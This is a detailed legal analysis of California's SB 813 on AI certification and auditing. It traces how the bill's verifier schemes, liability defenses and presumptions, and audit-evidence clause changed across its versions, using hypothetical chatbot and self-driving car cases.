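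### The five grounds for revocation

The Attorney General could revoke a designation on any of five grounds. The table tests each one against invented cases involving the nonprofit.

| Ground | A case it would cover | A case it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | The plan describes tests that the nonprofit has no means of running | The plan is honest but the annual reports are false |
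| The MRO systematically fails to adhere to its plan | It skips the promised tests for most of its clients | It skips them once, for the most dangerous product |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | A chatbot developer becomes its main donor in the second year | The developer was already its main donor, and the Attorney General overlooked this |
| New technology makes its methods obsolete | It tests only typed answers after most chatbots have switched to speech | Its methods were poor from the start |
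| A product it certified causes a significant harm | One wrong answer about a dose kills a patient | Thousands of patients suffer minor injuries, none of them significant alone |

The three advocacy groups objected that the bill's qualifying words would let an MRO mislead the state as long as it did not do so "materially," and depart from its plan as long as it did not do so "systemically." (The bill's word was "systematically," which points even more clearly to a repeated or deliberate pattern.) The objection to "materially" is weak, because without that word an MRO could lose its designation over a wrong date in a plan. The objection about departures from the plan is much stronger. An MRO that tested 99 chatbots properly and certified the hundredth without proper testing, as a favor, would not have failed systematically, but that one certification could do more harm than years of careless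 paperwork.

Two of the grounds for revocation could also have conflicted, even for a conscientious MRO. An MRO had to implement the plan it had submitted. Although supporters praised the bill for its ability to keep up with technology, it contained no procedure for amending a plan during the three-year term. An MRO that replaced its tests in the second year because chatbots had changed might be departing from its plan, but if it kept the old tests, its methods might become obsolete. An applicant could have protected itself by promising to update its tests regularly or by describing them in very general terms, though a general description would have made the plan harder for the Attorney General to assess.

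The ground about significant harm had the opposite problem, since it didn't require any fault by the MRO. If ten million people used a certified medical chatbot and it seriously injured one user in a million each year, any of those ten annual injuries might justify revocation, even if the chatbot were safer than the websites people consulted before. The Attorney General "may" revoke and presumably wouldn't in such a case, but that decision would rest on the Attorney General's discretion rather than on anything in the bill. An MRO might therefore reasonably avoid certifying the most popular products. A better test would be whether a competent MRO should have caught the fault. The January 2026 version moved partway toward that test by limiting this ground to a material harm of the type that the organization was supposed to verify.

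All five grounds depended on somebody noticing the problem. According to the committee's staff, the bill had no specific provision for how the Attorney General would monitor MROs, apart from reading their self-audits and annual reports. Developers would disclose incidents to the MRO, but the bill didn't require the MRO to pass urgent ones on to the state. If the pharmacy chatbot killed someone in February, the Attorney General might not have heard about it from the MRO until the annual report. An MRO's own staff would have known the most about its failures, but the whistleblower protections in its plan covered only people at certified developers.

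Revocation was also the bill's only penalty for an MRO. The Attorney General could not fine an MRO for a lapse or suspend its designation while it fixed the problem.

### What revocation would have done to existing certificates

Suppose the nonprofit certifies the pharmacy chatbot in March. In June the Attorney General discovers that the nonprofit's tests were a sham and revokes its designation. In August a customer takes a double dose on the chatbot's advice and is badly hurt. Does the developer still have a certificate?

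Nothing in the bill would have ended the chatbot's certification when the nonprofit lost its designation. The Attorney General could revoke an MRO's designation but had no power to decertify a chatbot directly. Only designated MROs had a duty to decertify products, so after June the bill would not have required the nonprofit to withdraw the certificate it had wrongly issued. Because each plan set the duration of its own certificates, the chatbot's might have had years left.

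The customer's lawyer would have had one good argument, that no MRO was certifying the product when the customer was injured. The defense applied if an MRO had certified the product "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries," and the bill defined an MRO as an entity that the Attorney General had designated. By August the nonprofit was no longer an MRO. The developer would have answered that the nonprofit was an MRO when it issued the certificate and that nobody had withdrawn the certificate. A court might well have sided with the customer, but the customer would have had to litigate the point while recovering from an overdose. The same doubt would have arisen whenever a designation expired after three years.

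Before revocation took effect, the bill was clearer and worse for injured people. The three advocacy groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They argued that the drone's developer would keep the defense even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to remove the MRO's designation, and even if the MRO had begun to decertify the developer. They were right, because the developer would still be certified until the revocation took effect.

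Under Ball's proposal, developers would have lost their protection when their certifier lost its license. That rule is harsh on a careful developer that chose its certifier in good faith. A compromise would have been to end the certificates after, say, 90 days, giving developers time to find another MRO, and sooner for any product involved in the misconduct. The March text included neither rule.

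### Drafting faults

The Judiciary Committee's staff found the definition of an MRO circular because it described an entity that the Attorney General had designated as an MRO and that performed an MRO's functions. Such circularity is a minor fault when another section lists the qualifications, as in many licensing laws that define a licensed professional as someone who holds a license. SB 813 had no such section, only considerations that the Attorney General had to weigh. Staff concluded that essentially any entity could apply.

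The Chamber of Commerce listed terms it considered too unclear, including "significant harm," "heightened care" and "incident report." It also wanted objective criteria in place of "acceptable mitigation of risk" and "viability and rigor." Supporters could fairly reply that some of this vagueness was deliberate, since they did not want a statute to lock in today's technical tests. That reply works for "rigor," because what counts as rigorous testing will change, but not for "significant harm." The Legislature could have defined that as a death, a serious injury or a loss above a certain sum, and new models would not make the definition out of date.

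"Heightened care" was the most misleading of these terms, because it sounds stricter than the "ordinary care" of negligence law but in effect meant that a developer had satisfied its MRO. The bill did not specify how much stricter the standard was, and it left the MRO to define the best practices by which it measured a developer's care.

The most basic uncertainty was over who or what would receive a certificate. An MRO was to certify the "exercise of heightened care" by developers and security vendors, yet it was to decertify *models and applications*. The defense in court depended on the certification of a model or application, although the list of an MRO's duties never told it to certify one. McNerney's announcement described panels that would certify "AI developers and vendors." The law firm Pillsbury also told its clients that the certification would go to developers. (Its summary mistakenly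 included the occupational therapy rule that McNerney had struck out, so it is not a careful guide to the text, but on this question the text really was unclear.)

Whether a certificate belonged to a developer or to a product mattered to anyone who might sue. Suppose a developer earns a certificate in April for its good testing procedures, then releases a new chatbot in June without testing it. If the certificate belongs to the developer, its lawyers can argue that the new chatbot is certified too. If it belongs to a product, the new chatbot is not certified and the developer cannot use the certificate as a defense.

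### The repairs of May 1

McNerney agreed to amendments at the committee's April hearing that appeared in the bill's May 1, 2025 version. One replaced the defense with a weaker presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The others dealt with certification and the Attorney General's powers.

MROs would now "certify qualified artificial intelligence models or artificial intelligence applications" that met their requirements. The committee had said this change made clear that MROs certify specific products, "not individuals or entities." In the example above, the untested June chatbot would clearly have lacked a certificate. However, the definition of an MRO still mentioned the certification of developers' care, and MROs still had to report on "developer and security vendor certifications." An MRO also had to "ensure" that developers exercised heightened care, which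 no outside body can promise.

The bill would have required the Attorney General to adopt regulations, with input from stakeholders, that set minimum requirements for plans. This largely made up for the ban on modifying a nonprofit's plan, because the Attorney General could announce in advance what every plan must contain. For instance, a regulation might have required each MRO to notify the state of a serious injury within days, or to issue certificates that would lapse if the MRO lost its designation. The bill did not require the Attorney General to include either provision.

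The regulations also had to include conflict-of-interest rules that, at a minimum, required MROs to report on their boards of directors and donors and to be open about their revenue from certification. This would have affected Fathom, whose website does not name its donors, if it had become an MRO. The rules improved on the March text, which made independence only a factor for the Attorney General to consider, but the bill still left MROs to audit themselves.

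The Attorney General could charge applicants and MROs fees to cover the reasonable cost of the work. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff still described the cost to the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, as unknown but potentially significant. The fees would have depended heavily on the number of MROs. If the work cost $1 million a year, five MROs would each owe $200,000 and would probably pass it on to the developers they certified. The staff mentioned only the workload of designating MROs, not the cost of supervising them afterward. This was consistent with the bill, which still included no duty to monitor MROs and kept the same five grounds for revocation.

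The new power to adopt any regulations "necessary to administer" the scheme might have allowed the Attorney General to fill some of these gaps, including what happens to certificates after a revocation. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee three weeks later, so the power was never used.

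## Whether certification should protect developers from lawsuits

Most of the 2025 dispute over SB 813 was about how a certificate would affect lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff tested the March text against a hypothetical accident. In it, a developer sells certified self-driving software to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems with the software but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Staff concluded that the pedestrian's family could hold neither company liable.

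Without SB 813, the family could sue both the fleet company and the developer. It could sue the fleet company for negligence, and breach would be fairly easy to prove because the company knew of the faults. The family could also sue the developer for negligence if it had evidence of carelessness, such as a failure to ever test the software in the dark. Or it could bring a strict liability claim against the developer, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. California has allowed bystanders to bring such claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), so the family could sue even though the pedestrian never bought the car or rode in it.

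The table shows what the family would have to prove under each version of the bill, assuming the software had been certified or, in the later versions, audited. The March row follows the staff's reading. The other rows are inferences from the texts, because no court has applied any version.

| Version | Against the developer | Against the fleet company |
|---|---|---|
| No SB 813 | Negligence, or a defective product | Negligence |
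| March 2025 | Intentional misconduct | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Negligence, with reasonable care presumed until contrary evidence comes in; or a defective product | Negligence |
| January 2026 | Negligence, or a defective product; the certificate is ordinary evidence | Negligence |
| June 2026 | The same, but missing a state standard is not enough by itself | The same, with the same limit |
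| Signed law | The same as June; an audit is relevant but not conclusive | The same as June; an audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### How the March 2025 defense worked

A defendant has to prove an affirmative defense, but the developer would only have had to show that its software was certified when the car hit the pedestrian. A judge could then have ended the case before trial, however careless the developer had been. The family could not have answered that the certifier's tests were poor, because under the California Legislature's March text the certificate itself was the defense. The text also made no exception for a developer that got its certificate by hiding bad test results, although the family could have tried to argue that this was intentional misconduct.

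The timing rule could have produced strange results. Suppose the developer writes the faulty code in January, releases it without a certificate in February and gets one on March 1. If the car kills someone on March 2, the developer has a complete defense, even though all its carelessness came before anyone assessed the product. If the certifier withdraws the certificate on March 3 and a second car kills someone on March 4, the developer has no defense, even if it has behaved perfectly since.

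Staff read the defense as protecting "any party," including deployers and end users, because the text did not limit it to developers. Taken literally, the text would also have protected the certifier, called a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). If the family had sued the MRO for carelessly certifying dangerous software, the MRO could have used its own certificate as a defense. This is an inference, and a court might have refused to read the bill that way, but nothing in the text ruled it out.

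Staff thought the only defendant left might be the Attorney General, for designating the MRO. That suit would probably have failed too, because section 818.4 of the Government Code generally protects public bodies from liability for discretionary licensing decisions.

The family's best chance of winning was the exception for intentional misconduct. Staff called it "an extremely high bar," and three advocacy groups opposing the bill assumed that it required an intention to cause the harm. The bill did not define the term. California courts use a similar term, "willful misconduct," which can include deliberately doing something knowing that it will probably cause serious injury. The family would have argued that putting cars with known faults on the road was misconduct of that kind. A court might have agreed, so staff were slightly too confident that the fleet company would escape liability.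 The developer, which in the example may not have known about the faults, faced much less risk.

### The argument for legal certainty

The bill's findings justified the defense on the grounds that "[r]educing litigation risk encourages investment and fosters innovation." They added that it would also promote heightened care. People usually take more care when they can be sued, but supporters saw the defense as a reward for volunteering to meet a stricter standard than the law otherwise imposed.

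Certainty is valuable to a careful developer. Under negligence law, the maker of the self-driving software might learn whether its tests were adequate only when a jury decides, years after the accident. By then the jury knows which test would have caught the fault, so leaving it out can look foolish even if it was one of a thousand possible tests. A certifier would have had to choose the tests before the accident, without knowing which one would matter.

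The supporters' open letter linked wide adoption of AI to trust and to "legal and regulatory clarity." Their point is easiest to see with deployers. A small hospital that buys diagnostic software cannot test it the way a specialist can. If the hospital picks a certified product and follows the instructions, it has a good argument that it did all anyone could expect. The fleet company has no such argument, because it had found the faults. McNerney could have protected only deployers that had no warning of a problem, but the March text also protected those that ignored one.

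Staff suggested that certification might attract developers without a legal defense, simply because deployers, consumers and government purchasing officers would trust certified products. That incentive would not weaken injured people's legal claims. A supporter of the legal defense could reply that a new certifier has no reputation, so the first developers to sign up would pay for a mark that no customer recognizes, whereas the defense would have been valuable from the first day.

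### The arguments against the defense

The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that courts could already take good standards into account. A company that had followed an MRO's meaningful standards could tell the jury that it had therefore met its duty of care. But if the standards were inadequate, the defense would take away the rights of the people they had failed to protect. On this view, the defense would change the result of a lawsuit mainly when the MRO had done its job badly.

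The association's members earn their living from suits like these, but that does not affect whether its argument is sound. The argument does omit two substantial benefits of the defense. Even where the standards are good, the defense would save a careful developer the cost of a trial and the risk that a jury gets the question wrong. But it would also shift the risk of error to injured people. A certifier can get the question wrong too, and the family of the dead pedestrian would then bear the whole loss. The federal vaccine program that Ball cited also restricts lawsuits, but it compensates people whom vaccines injure, whereas SB 813 had no compensation fund.

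The three advocacy groups pointed out that the defense would cover a developer that recklessly cut corners in design and training because a competitor was about to release its own product. Manufacturers make things safe partly to avoid being sued, so removing the threat would remove a business reason for safety. The groups also disagreed that the state had to offer developers legal protection in return for their cooperation, since policymakers could just regulate them as they regulate makers of other products that can do great harm.

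They also listed dangers they thought called for stronger incentives, including scams, voter manipulation, discrimination and child sexual abuse material. Much of this list was irrelevant because the defense applied only to claims for personal injury or property damage. It would probably not have affected a discrimination suit, for example. The groups had a stronger argument about physical accidents.

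Staff's most original objection was about deployers. If the fleet company buys certified software, runs its own safety tests and finds a fault, a plaintiff may later use that knowledge to show intentional misconduct. If it never tests, nobody can show that it meant any harm. The bill would therefore have given the company a reason not to test, whereas ordinary negligence law would have encouraged testing.

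Staff also predicted that certified developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. This goes a bit too far, because the defense depended on having a certificate at the time of the injury, which would have given a developer a strong reason to keep its certifier satisfied after release. But MRO plans had to provide for developers to disclose the risks they detected, and a developer might have lost its certificate over a risk it disclosed. It might therefore have preferred not to look too hard for new faults, so the certifier's own ability to find them would have mattered a great deal.

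SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum that every covered developer had to meet, which staff called a floor for AI governance. They thought SB 813 set a ceiling, because a developer that did just enough to stay certified would owe injured people nothing more. They also saw a conflict with SB 243, which gave people a right to sue over companion chatbots. If a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, SB 813's defense could have blocked the family's claim even though SB 243 was written to allow it.

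No answer to the Consumer Attorneys fully justifies the legal defense in the March 2025 version of the bill. A legislature could reasonably limit some lawsuits in exchange for better safety testing, but it would first want to know that the tests were good, and at that time neither the standards nor the certifiers existed. A narrower defense, perhaps with exceptions for recklessness and known faults, would have been easier to justify.

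### How much the May 2025 presumption would have added

The May 1 text replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it.

The presumption covered only developers, so SB 813 would not have affected the family's right to sue the fleet company. The family could also have tried to sue the MRO. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher that had given them its seal of approval. The family's case would have been harder because the shoe buyer said she had relied on the seal, while the pedestrian had probably never heard of the certificate.

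How much the presumption would have helped the developer depends on the Evidence Code, which divides rebuttable presumptions into two kinds.

- **Presumptions about producing evidence (sections 603 and 604).** These exist only to help a court decide the case in front of it. The jury must accept the presumed fact until the other side introduces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The presumption then drops out, and the jury decides on the evidence alone.
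- **Presumptions about the burden of proof (sections 605 and 606).** These serve some wider public policy, such as the stability of property titles. The other side has to persuade the jury that the presumed fact is untrue.

The May text did not specify which kind of presumption it created. Its sentence about contrary evidence resembles section 604, but the goal of encouraging developers to take more care is a wider public policy, which fits section 605 better.

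In an ordinary negligence suit, it would hardly have mattered whether the presumption affected the burden of proof or the burden of producing evidence. If it affected the burden of proof, the family would have had to persuade the jury that the developer had been careless, but section 521 of the same code already puts that burden on anyone who claims that another person failed to use due care. If it affected the burden of producing evidence, the family would have had to offer some evidence of carelessness, such as an engineer's testimony that the developer ignored reports of near misses at night. The family would have needed such evidence anyway, because without it a judge would normally end the case before it reached the jury.

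Judging from the code, the presumption therefore seems to have given developers almost nothing in most negligence cases. But it could have mattered if the car had suddenly driven onto a sidewalk. The family might then have relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence. Section 646 makes that doctrine a presumption too, so the court would have had one presumption favoring the family and another favoring the developer, and the May text contained no rule for resolving the conflict. A state-backed certificate might also have impressed jurors or led a plaintiff's lawyer to settle for less.

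The wording of the May text also made the strength of the presumption uncertain. Section 604 requires only that the plaintiff's evidence *could* support a finding of carelessness, which is a fairly easy test to meet. The May text referred to evidence that "the court finds contrary to the presumption." A developer might have argued that this let the judge weigh the evidence first and keep a weak case from the jury. If a court had agreed, the presumption would have protected developers much more than the analysis above suggests.

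The presumption would have been irrelevant in a strict liability suit, where reasonable care is no defense. The family could have argued that the software's design was defective because it failed to recognize pedestrians in dark clothing. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), one way to prove a design defect is to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A certificate might have helped the developer prove this, but it would not have ended the case.

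This weakened developers' protection much more than the change from "defense" to "presumption" might suggest. In March a certificate would have defeated both kinds of claim, but by May it had no direct effect on one kind and very little on the other. Supporters had said that legal protection would persuade developers to volunteer, but a well-advised developer would have noticed how little protection remained.

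### Did the January 2026 bill keep any protection?

The bill stalled in May 2025, and McNerney amended it again on January 5, 2026. The Senate floor analysis from later that month could leave a reader thinking that the presumption survived, because its section on costs warns that "creating a rebuttable presumption" could put pressure on trial court budgets.

That warning was left over from the previous May, as the January bill almost certainly no longer contained the presumption. The same note gives the Department of Justice's cost of designating MROs, but the January bill had no MROs and gave the job of designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) to a new commission. The analysis's summary of the bill lists no liability clause. On CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, the sentence about the presumption appears in the May 2025 digest but not in the January one. BillSponsor's *California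 Senate Bill 813* (2026) reproduces the January digest, which mentions no protection from lawsuits.

The presumption favored defendants, so it should have discouraged lawsuits if it had any effect. Yet Appropriations staff wrote in their cost estimate that it might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have brought. Their prediction of more complicated trials was more plausible, since the parties might have fought over whether a certificate was valid and what it proved. They put the staffing cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500.

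The January bill still provided for certification, so the developer of the self-driving software could have offered its certificate to the jury as one piece of evidence that it had been careful, and the family could have attacked the certifier's methods. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, was still promoting the bill as bringing together "legal risk mitigation" and business incentives. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, described the January text more accurately when it complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives."

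The floor analysis lists the Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups as opponents, along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group. It does not give the foundation's reasons. The foundation may have objected to something other than protection from lawsuits, since it was not on the committee's April 2025 list of opponents and the January bill no longer offered that protection.

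By July 2026, none of these groups was on the Assembly privacy committee staff's list of opponents. The organizations still opposed were TechNet, the Valley Industry and Commerce Association and, unless the bill was amended, the California Chamber of Commerce. The Consumer Attorneys probably dropped off the list because the bill no longer included the legal defense, which was the sole subject of the passage the Judiciary Committee quoted from their letter. The advocacy groups had also objected to giving public authority to private bodies, and the 2026 versions gave the state a larger role in setting standards.

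The June 16 text introduced a new kind of liability clause, which said that the chapter did not "establish liability solely for failure to comply" with one of the commission's standards. The 2025 version of the bill had protected developers that met a standard, while this clause gave slight protection to those that didn't. If the fleet company's cars had failed to meet a state safety standard, the family could not have won by proving that alone, but it could still have sued for negligence.

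### An audit as evidence under the signed law

The clause about audits came from amendments that McNerney accepted in the Assembly privacy committee in July 2026. The signed version, section 8898.4(b), covers lawsuits that blame a defendant for harm from an AI system it built, changed or used. If an auditor followed one of the standards "identified" under the law, the existence of that audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

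This is close to what courts already do. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, complying with a statute or regulation does not rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. It treats industry custom in much the same way, as evidence the jury can consider but not as conclusive. The Consumer Attorneys described the same approach in 2025 when they argued that no special defense was needed, and on the main question about lawsuits, the plaintiffs' lawyers got what they asked for.

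The California Supreme Court discussed the Restatement's rule in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A child became severely ill after taking aspirin whose package warned of the danger in English, but his mother could read only Spanish. The court accepted that meeting a regulation is not always enough, but held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving out a Spanish warning, because federal and state rules required warnings only in English. Complying with a legal standard can therefore sometimes settle a negligence question in the defendant's favor.

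Section 8898.4(b) seems to prevent an audit alone from producing a similar result. If so, an AI company with a flawless audit may be in a slightly weaker position than an aspirin manufacturer that follows the labeling rules. The difference makes sense because public officials wrote the labeling rules after weighing the costs of warnings in many languages, whereas an AI audit may follow a standard that no official has approved.

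The clause might help defendants a little in strict liability cases. California courts have long been wary of letting a manufacturer defend a product by showing that it followed industry custom, since the claim is about the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the state Supreme Court held that such evidence may be admissible in a design defect case, depending on why a party offers it. Section 8898.4(b) covers any action over harm from AI, not only negligence claims, so a developer could plausibly argue that the Legislature has settled that an audit is relevant to whether its design was defective. The family could plausibly answer that an audit of the developer's paperwork is not evidence about the software's design.

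The clause is also loosely worded. The July draft referred to an audit performed "on the system or model," but the signed version dropped those words, so the audit need not have examined the software that killed the pedestrian. It need not have been carried out by an IVO either. The clause makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, but doesn't mention the result. A judge would presumably give little weight to an audit of the wrong product, and could exclude it if it was likely to mislead the jury.

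In the pedestrian's case, an audit could easily hurt the fleet company. If the company had hired an auditor in the spring, and the auditor had reported that managers were ignoring drivers' complaints about the software, the company could tell the jury that it had chosen to be audited, but the family's lawyer would read the report aloud. If the auditor had found good procedures instead, the company could use the report as evidence of care, but it would still have to explain why it deployed software with faults it knew about.

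### "Identified" standards and the pressure to get an audit

The Business Software Alliance, the leading trade group for business software companies, raised two objections to this clause the week before the bill's final votes. Its August 25 letter, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), argued that nobody could tell which standards were "identified" under the bill, and that audits might become mandatory in practice. The group's members include Microsoft and OpenAI.

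The July draft referred to a standard "published" under the chapter, which was clear because a state commission would publish the standards. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its power to write standards, and changed "published" to "identified" in the clause. The alliance complained that the bill did not establish who identifies a standard, by what process, or how a court should decide whether it applies to a particular AI system.

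The signed law partly answers which standards count. When the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) writes its criteria for IVOs, it must "identify and consider" existing standards, frameworks and best practices. The natural reading is that a standard counts if GovOps identified it during that work. But the law lets the agency draw on material from AI auditors and AI companies, so a developer's own guidelines might qualify. GovOps must publish the "requirements or criteria" it identifies, but the law doesn't expressly require it to publish a list of standards. Some of the standards may also cover how auditors should behave, such as rules on their independence, and an audit could follow those rules without helping to explain why a car failed to stop.

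The alliance was right about the drafting, but the consequences are probably modest. If a court decides that a standard was not "identified," the defendant can still offer the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence, and if the court decides that it was, the other side can still argue that the audit proves very little. GovOps could remove most of the doubt by publishing a list of the standards it has identified and what each one covers.

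The second objection is about companies that decide against an audit. Section 8898.4(a) lets companies build, sell and run AI systems in California without hiring an IVO or having a covered AI audit. It also does not establish liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. A state official therefore could not use SB 813 to take the fleet company's cars off the road because the company had no audit, and the family could not win just by proving that the company ignored an identified standard.

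Neither assurance would stop the family's lawyer from telling the jury that the company knew about the faults and never asked an outsider to look at them. Section 8898.4(b) covers only audits that took place. The company might argue that the lack of an audit is irrelevant because the Legislature didn't address it, but negligence law generally lets a jury consider what careful companies in the same business do. The alliance's worry is therefore reasonable, and section 8898.4(a) does not remove it.

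The alliance asked for a sentence saying that the lack of an audit, the decision not to engage an IVO, or the failure to follow an identified standard "may not independently be used" to establish negligence, fault or liability. The Assembly amended the bill again the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but the signed law does not include that sentence. It would have made less difference than the alliance hoped, because "independently" means much the same as "solely," and the family could still have used the missing audit together with its other evidence. To remove the pressure, the Legislature would have had to bar juries from hearing about missing audits at all.

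Legal pressure on companies to hire an IVO is likely to be weak for now, because GovOps has not yet designated any and a jury can hardly expect a company to hire one. The pressure will grow if audits become common. If most operators of self-driving fleets have outsiders check their software, for example, an operator that doesn't will have trouble persuading a jury that it was careful.

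## How the bill was amended and what became law

Lawmakers amended SB 813 eight times between its introduction on February 21, 2025, and its final votes on August 30, 2026. The table groups the versions by their main idea.

| Version | Main idea | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven | McNerney replaced the text |
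| March and May 2025 | The Attorney General designates MROs, which certify AI products | Senate Judiciary Committee, 10–0; held in Senate Appropriations on May 23 |
| January 2026 | A state commission designates IVOs, which certify AI products | Senate, 31–7 |
| June and July 2026 | A state commission writes two tiers of safety standards for auditors and IVOs to apply | Assembly privacy committee, 11–2; Assembly Appropriations, 11–3 |
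| August 2026 | GovOps writes criteria for designating IVOs, with no commission and no safety standards | Assembly, 67–6, and Senate, 37–0, on August 30; signed September 9 |

These counts come from the Legislature's official history. LegiScan shows 39 senators in favor on August 30 instead of 37, but both sources show no votes against the bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025 without giving a reason. A California legislative session lasts two years, so McNerney could rewrite the same bill and bring it back in January 2026.

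### A commission instead of the Attorney General

The January 2026 version created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission inside GovOps to designate verifiers, now called IVOs. The change appears to respond to opponents' complaint that the Attorney General's office lacked technical expertise, although the legislative record doesn't explain it.

The commission would have had eight members, six of them chosen by the governor. Members could not work for an AI developer or deployer, or own shares in an AI company except through a fund. After leaving, they would have had to wait a year before taking a job with an IVO. One hastily drafted provision reserved a seat for somebody with a comprehensive understanding of AI models or applications "that employ fewer than 100 employees," which presumably referred to small companies.

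IVOs would still have certified products, but their plans had to be much more specific than in 2025. For each risk it wanted to verify, an applicant had to define an acceptable level, choose a way to measure it, set a target and explain how it would keep checking. The nonprofit that wanted to certify medical chatbots might have proposed a limit of one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions about doses, tested monthly. The commission also had to consider how the applicant would catch risks created by changes to a product after certification, which might have covered the pharmacy chain that rewrites its chatbot's instructions.

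The applicant would still have decided what level of risk was acceptable. The commission could have approved or rejected a plan but not changed it, like the Attorney General under the 2025 version of the bill. Its other work would have been mostly advisory. It would have compared the standards IVOs used, kept a public list of IVOs, and advised state agencies on buying AI.

### Two tiers of state standards

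By June, McNerney was working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee would hear SB 813 next. His bill would create standards for the auditors in the registry proposed by her bill, AB 1405. The June text made SB 813 operative only if AB 1405 also became law.

This version took standard-setting away from private bodies. A seven-member commission would write voluntary standards of two kinds:

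- **Minimum compliance standards** would help an auditor determine whether an AI system met the requirements of state law.
- **Advanced safety standards** would help an IVO determine whether a system "substantially exceeds" those requirements, follows emerging best practices and achieves demonstrable results.

California's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A minimum standard might have specified how an auditor should check that the protocol existed and that the chatbot followed it. An advanced standard might have covered how often the chatbot recognized a user who only hinted at suicide. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs under this version as "effectively super-auditors."

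The June text was the closest SB 813 came to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, because a public body would have decided what counted as safe and private bodies would have checked compliance. Unlike their proposal, it did not require companies to take part. The June text also removed certification and the plans that applicants had to file.

The amendments also removed the commission's independence rules. The January version barred anyone who worked for an AI company from serving, but the June version reserved two of the seven seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one large and one small. This gave the commission practical knowledge of the industry, but it also gave the industry a vote on the standards for judging its products.

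The June text let the governor pick five members directly. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, objected to the governor's control and said it would support the bill if the Legislature could appoint "a meaningful share." McNerney agreed in July to let the Speaker of the Assembly choose the civil society member and the Senate Rules Committee choose the labor member. The governor would still have appointed a majority, four of the seven members, because the same amendments replaced the president of the state accountancy board with an accountant chosen by the governor. (The Assembly Appropriations Committee counted five governor's appointees in its analysis, which would make eight members.)

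The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough to write standards for every industry that uses AI. Committee staff suggested giving the commission more staff, or having working groups draft each standard and the full commission adopt it. The bill already required working groups, but the July text did not add the extra staff or the formal adoption process.

The privacy committee's analysis attributes the remaining July amendments only to "stakeholder feedback." These amendments directed the commission to align its work with existing auditing standards and to consider whether a would-be IVO had competent staff and could manage conflicts of interest. They also replaced an annual review of each standard with a "regular" one, so that the commission would not spend all its time on reviews as the standards accumulated.

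### How the commission disappeared

In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the commission would cost the state's General Fund an unknown amount every year, "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars." The commission would have needed outside AI experts to turn the working groups' ideas into standards, staff to take each standard through formal rulemaking, and a website where experts could submit their own standards. The Business and Consumer Services Agency, which had opened only on July 1, would have been responsible for the work.

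The California Department of Technology feared that the commission's recommendations would compete with its own. SB 53 already requires the department to advise the Legislature on whether to update the legal definitions for frontier models. The department also expected the two bodies to consult many of the same people, who might tire of being consulted twice.

On August 13, the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that removed its dependence on AB 1405. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards and gave the remaining work to GovOps. The official record lists no one as having requested these changes. The most likely reasons are cost and the Department of Technology's objection. Writing standards accounted for much of the expected work, and GovOps is the department's parent agency, so one agency could now coordinate both jobs. But lawmakers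 could have kept a smaller commission or had GovOps write a few standards, and the record contains no explanation of why they did neither.

That same day, the Assembly voted 54–18 to suspend one of its rules, withdrew the bill from the Rules Committee and sent it toward a floor vote. Both houses passed the bill six days later, and no policy committee held a hearing on the version without a commission.

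The Assembly amended the bill once more on August 26. Two days earlier, the definition of an IVO had excluded any body with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final text drops "financial" and expressly lets the assessed company pay the IVO. The Assembly's last floor analysis still describes the bill as requiring IVOs to be "financially independent," which overstates what the law requires.

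By the time of the final votes, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed only Anthropic, Encode and Fathom as supporters and only the Business Software Alliance as an opponent. No one published a cost estimate for the final version. The Assembly's analysis lists the cost as "unknown," and the Senate's repeats estimates for the Attorney General's scheme and the commission, neither of which was still in the bill. GovBuddy shows a summary describing the commission above the signed text, which no longer includes one.

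### Applying to become an IVO

Suppose the medical chatbot nonprofit decides to apply under the signed law. It will have to send GovOps four things:

1. Qualifications that show it is competent.
2. Information that addresses the designation criteria, which GovOps has yet to write.
3. The benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
4. Any documents GovOps needs to check that the application is accurate.

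This is much less than the ten-part plan the 2025 bill required. The nonprofit does not have to explain how developers will report incidents to it, or what happens when a product it has assessed gets worse. It must name its tests, though, while the 2025 bill often required only its "approach."

When GovOps writes the criteria, it must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify the measurements behind that assessment, has staff with enough technical expertise, can manage conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

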